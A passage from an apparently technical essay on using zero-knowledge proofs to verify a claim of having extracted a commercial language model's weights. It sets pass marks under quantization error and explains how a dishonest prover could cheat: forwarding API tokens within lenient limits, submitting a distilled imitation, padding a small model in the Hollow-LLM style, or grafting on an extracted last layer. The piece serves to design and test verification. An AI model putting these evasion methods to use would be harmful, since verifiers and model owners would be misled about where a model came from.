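A test that allows no mismatches would reject even a perfect copy, because the proof and the API run slightly different calculations. Commercial models use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round after each step. As Song points out, zkLLM, zkGPT and FlashProve instead prove an integer or fixed-point version, and the conversion changes some answers. In Solberg's summary, FlashProve's integer model picks a different next token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. For Sable, the figure is 13.7%.

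At a mismatch rate of 6.8%, the chance of agreeing on all 1,375 prompts is about one in 10⁴², so a claimant with exactly the right weights would almost certainly fail.

The API's answers also vary slightly from run to run, and the provider may serve a compressed model. When Solberg simulated two common 8-bit versions of Qwen2.5-32B, they disagreed with the 16-bit original at 4.5% and 6.1% of positions. Many providers also add a hidden system prompt to each request. A claimant who doesn't know that prompt would give the copy a different input from the one the real model received.

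Comparing long replies understates how closely two models agree, because one changed token can alter everything after it. If two models agree on 99% of tokens, they will produce the same 200-token reply only about 13% of the time. The verifier should therefore give both models the same text and compare only the next token.

The verifier can measure these sources of disagreement before setting a pass mark, by sending the same prompts to the API twice and running a known open model through the proof system. Suppose the measurements suggest that a genuine copy would disagree on 10% of prompts and the best imitation on 20%. With 1,375 prompts, the verifier could accept up to 200 mismatches. The genuine copy should produce about 138 and the imitation about 275, and each has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being misclassified.

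The claimant may not have to prove every answer. South and colleagues propose a strategy called "predict, then prove", in which the model answers at once and the proof comes later. Here, the claimant would send all 1,375 answers first, and the verifier would then demand proofs for a random selection. To pass, the owner of the imitation would typically have to replace about 75 of its wrong answers with real ones from the API, and could not produce a valid proof for any of the replacements. Allowing for the chance that the imitation does unusually well, 500 proofs keep the overall risk of accepting it below one in a million. FlashProve could generate them in about an hour and 20 minutes.

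### Comparing probabilities instead of words

The most likely token is a crude basis for comparing models. Suppose the original gives "red" a probability of 50% and "blue" 49%. A genuine copy, after rounding, might give 49% and 50%, while an imitation might give 80% and 15%. The imitation's most likely token matches the original's and the genuine copy's does not, even though the genuine copy's probabilities are much closer.

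If the API returns probabilities, the claimant can prove that the copy's values for the same tokens lie within an agreed tolerance of the API's. A genuine copy is then not penalized for near-ties, and an imitation has to reproduce up to 20 numbers per prompt instead of one word. The verifier still has to allow for rounding and for variation in the API's own output. South and colleagues also make their later audits conditional on randomness in the answers and on "reasonable accuracy bounds due to quantization".

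Another option is to prove the floating-point calculation itself. In Song's design, the provider commits to the number formats it actually uses and to limits on the rounding error of each operation. The proof checks randomly chosen pieces of the calculation against those limits. In tests on five open models, these checks wrongly rejected none of 1.85 million blocks of honest matrix calculations.

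Song's default settings, however, are too lenient for checking an extraction claim. They let a prover substitute just under half of the tokens in every reply, so a cheat could forward those tokens from the API and still pass. Lowering the limits from 50% to 10% raises the number of sampled pieces from 315 to 2,073 and requires about 6.6 times as much proving work. The design is also less mature than FlashProve. Its full-strength tests used a model with only 0.6 billion weights, and its newest version still lacks a complete argument that it is zero-knowledge.

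### The distilled imitation

The most serious objection to this approach is that a model can pass without containing any of the original's weights. The proof shows that the committed weights gave the answers, but not where those weights came from, so someone who has trained a good enough imitation can commit to it and produce a valid proof.

Liu and colleagues note that model-extraction attacks usually assume the attacker knows neither the exact architecture nor the training data, and they cite successful attacks in image classification, image translation and natural language processing.

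A strict pass mark would help if imitations always fell well below the original's accuracy in reproducing its own outputs, as in image-classification experiments where even a well-informed imitator reached at most 93.4% fidelity. But Sable's conversion to integers leaves genuine weights with only 86.3% agreement. These figures come from different tasks and can't be compared directly, but they show that a proof system can add as much error as the difference between a real copy and a good imitation, in which case no pass mark can distinguish them.

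The verifier's threshold must also be higher than in an ordinary ownership dispute. Liu and colleagues describe judges who set the threshold by training independent models, imitations of the accuser's model, or both. Those judges count imitations as stolen, so they set the threshold low enough to catch them. The verifier of an extraction claim needs to exclude imitations, so the threshold must be above the best one anyone could have made. The verifier can estimate this by training several imitations on a realistic number of API answers, but can't rule out that the claimant is better at distillation. A pass therefore means that the copy is closer to the original than any imitation the verifier trained.

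Harder prompts may widen the difference between the genuine copy and the imitations. The verifier could use questions that the real model gets wrong, as well as inputs that an imitator would rarely have trained on, such as random strings of tokens. The genuine copy and the trial imitations should be tested on the same prompts, since rounding may also make the genuine copy disagree with the original more often on strange inputs.

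The size of the committed model is weaker evidence than it looks. Song cites an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a network has a large architecture but many of its weights are zero or follow a simple pattern, so it does far less computation than its size suggests. A dishonest prover could disguise a small imitation this way, and a proof that hides the weights would also hide the padding.

The claimant can add the last-layer proof, using the same commitment. An imitation narrower than the original would fail this proof, because its last layer spans too few dimensions to contain the original's logit vectors. But someone who had extracted only the last layer could attach it to their own network and train that network to imitate the rest of the model. This hybrid would pass the last-layer proof because it contains the extracted layer, and it might also pass the behavioural test, even though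 it has none of the weights from the original's earlier layers.
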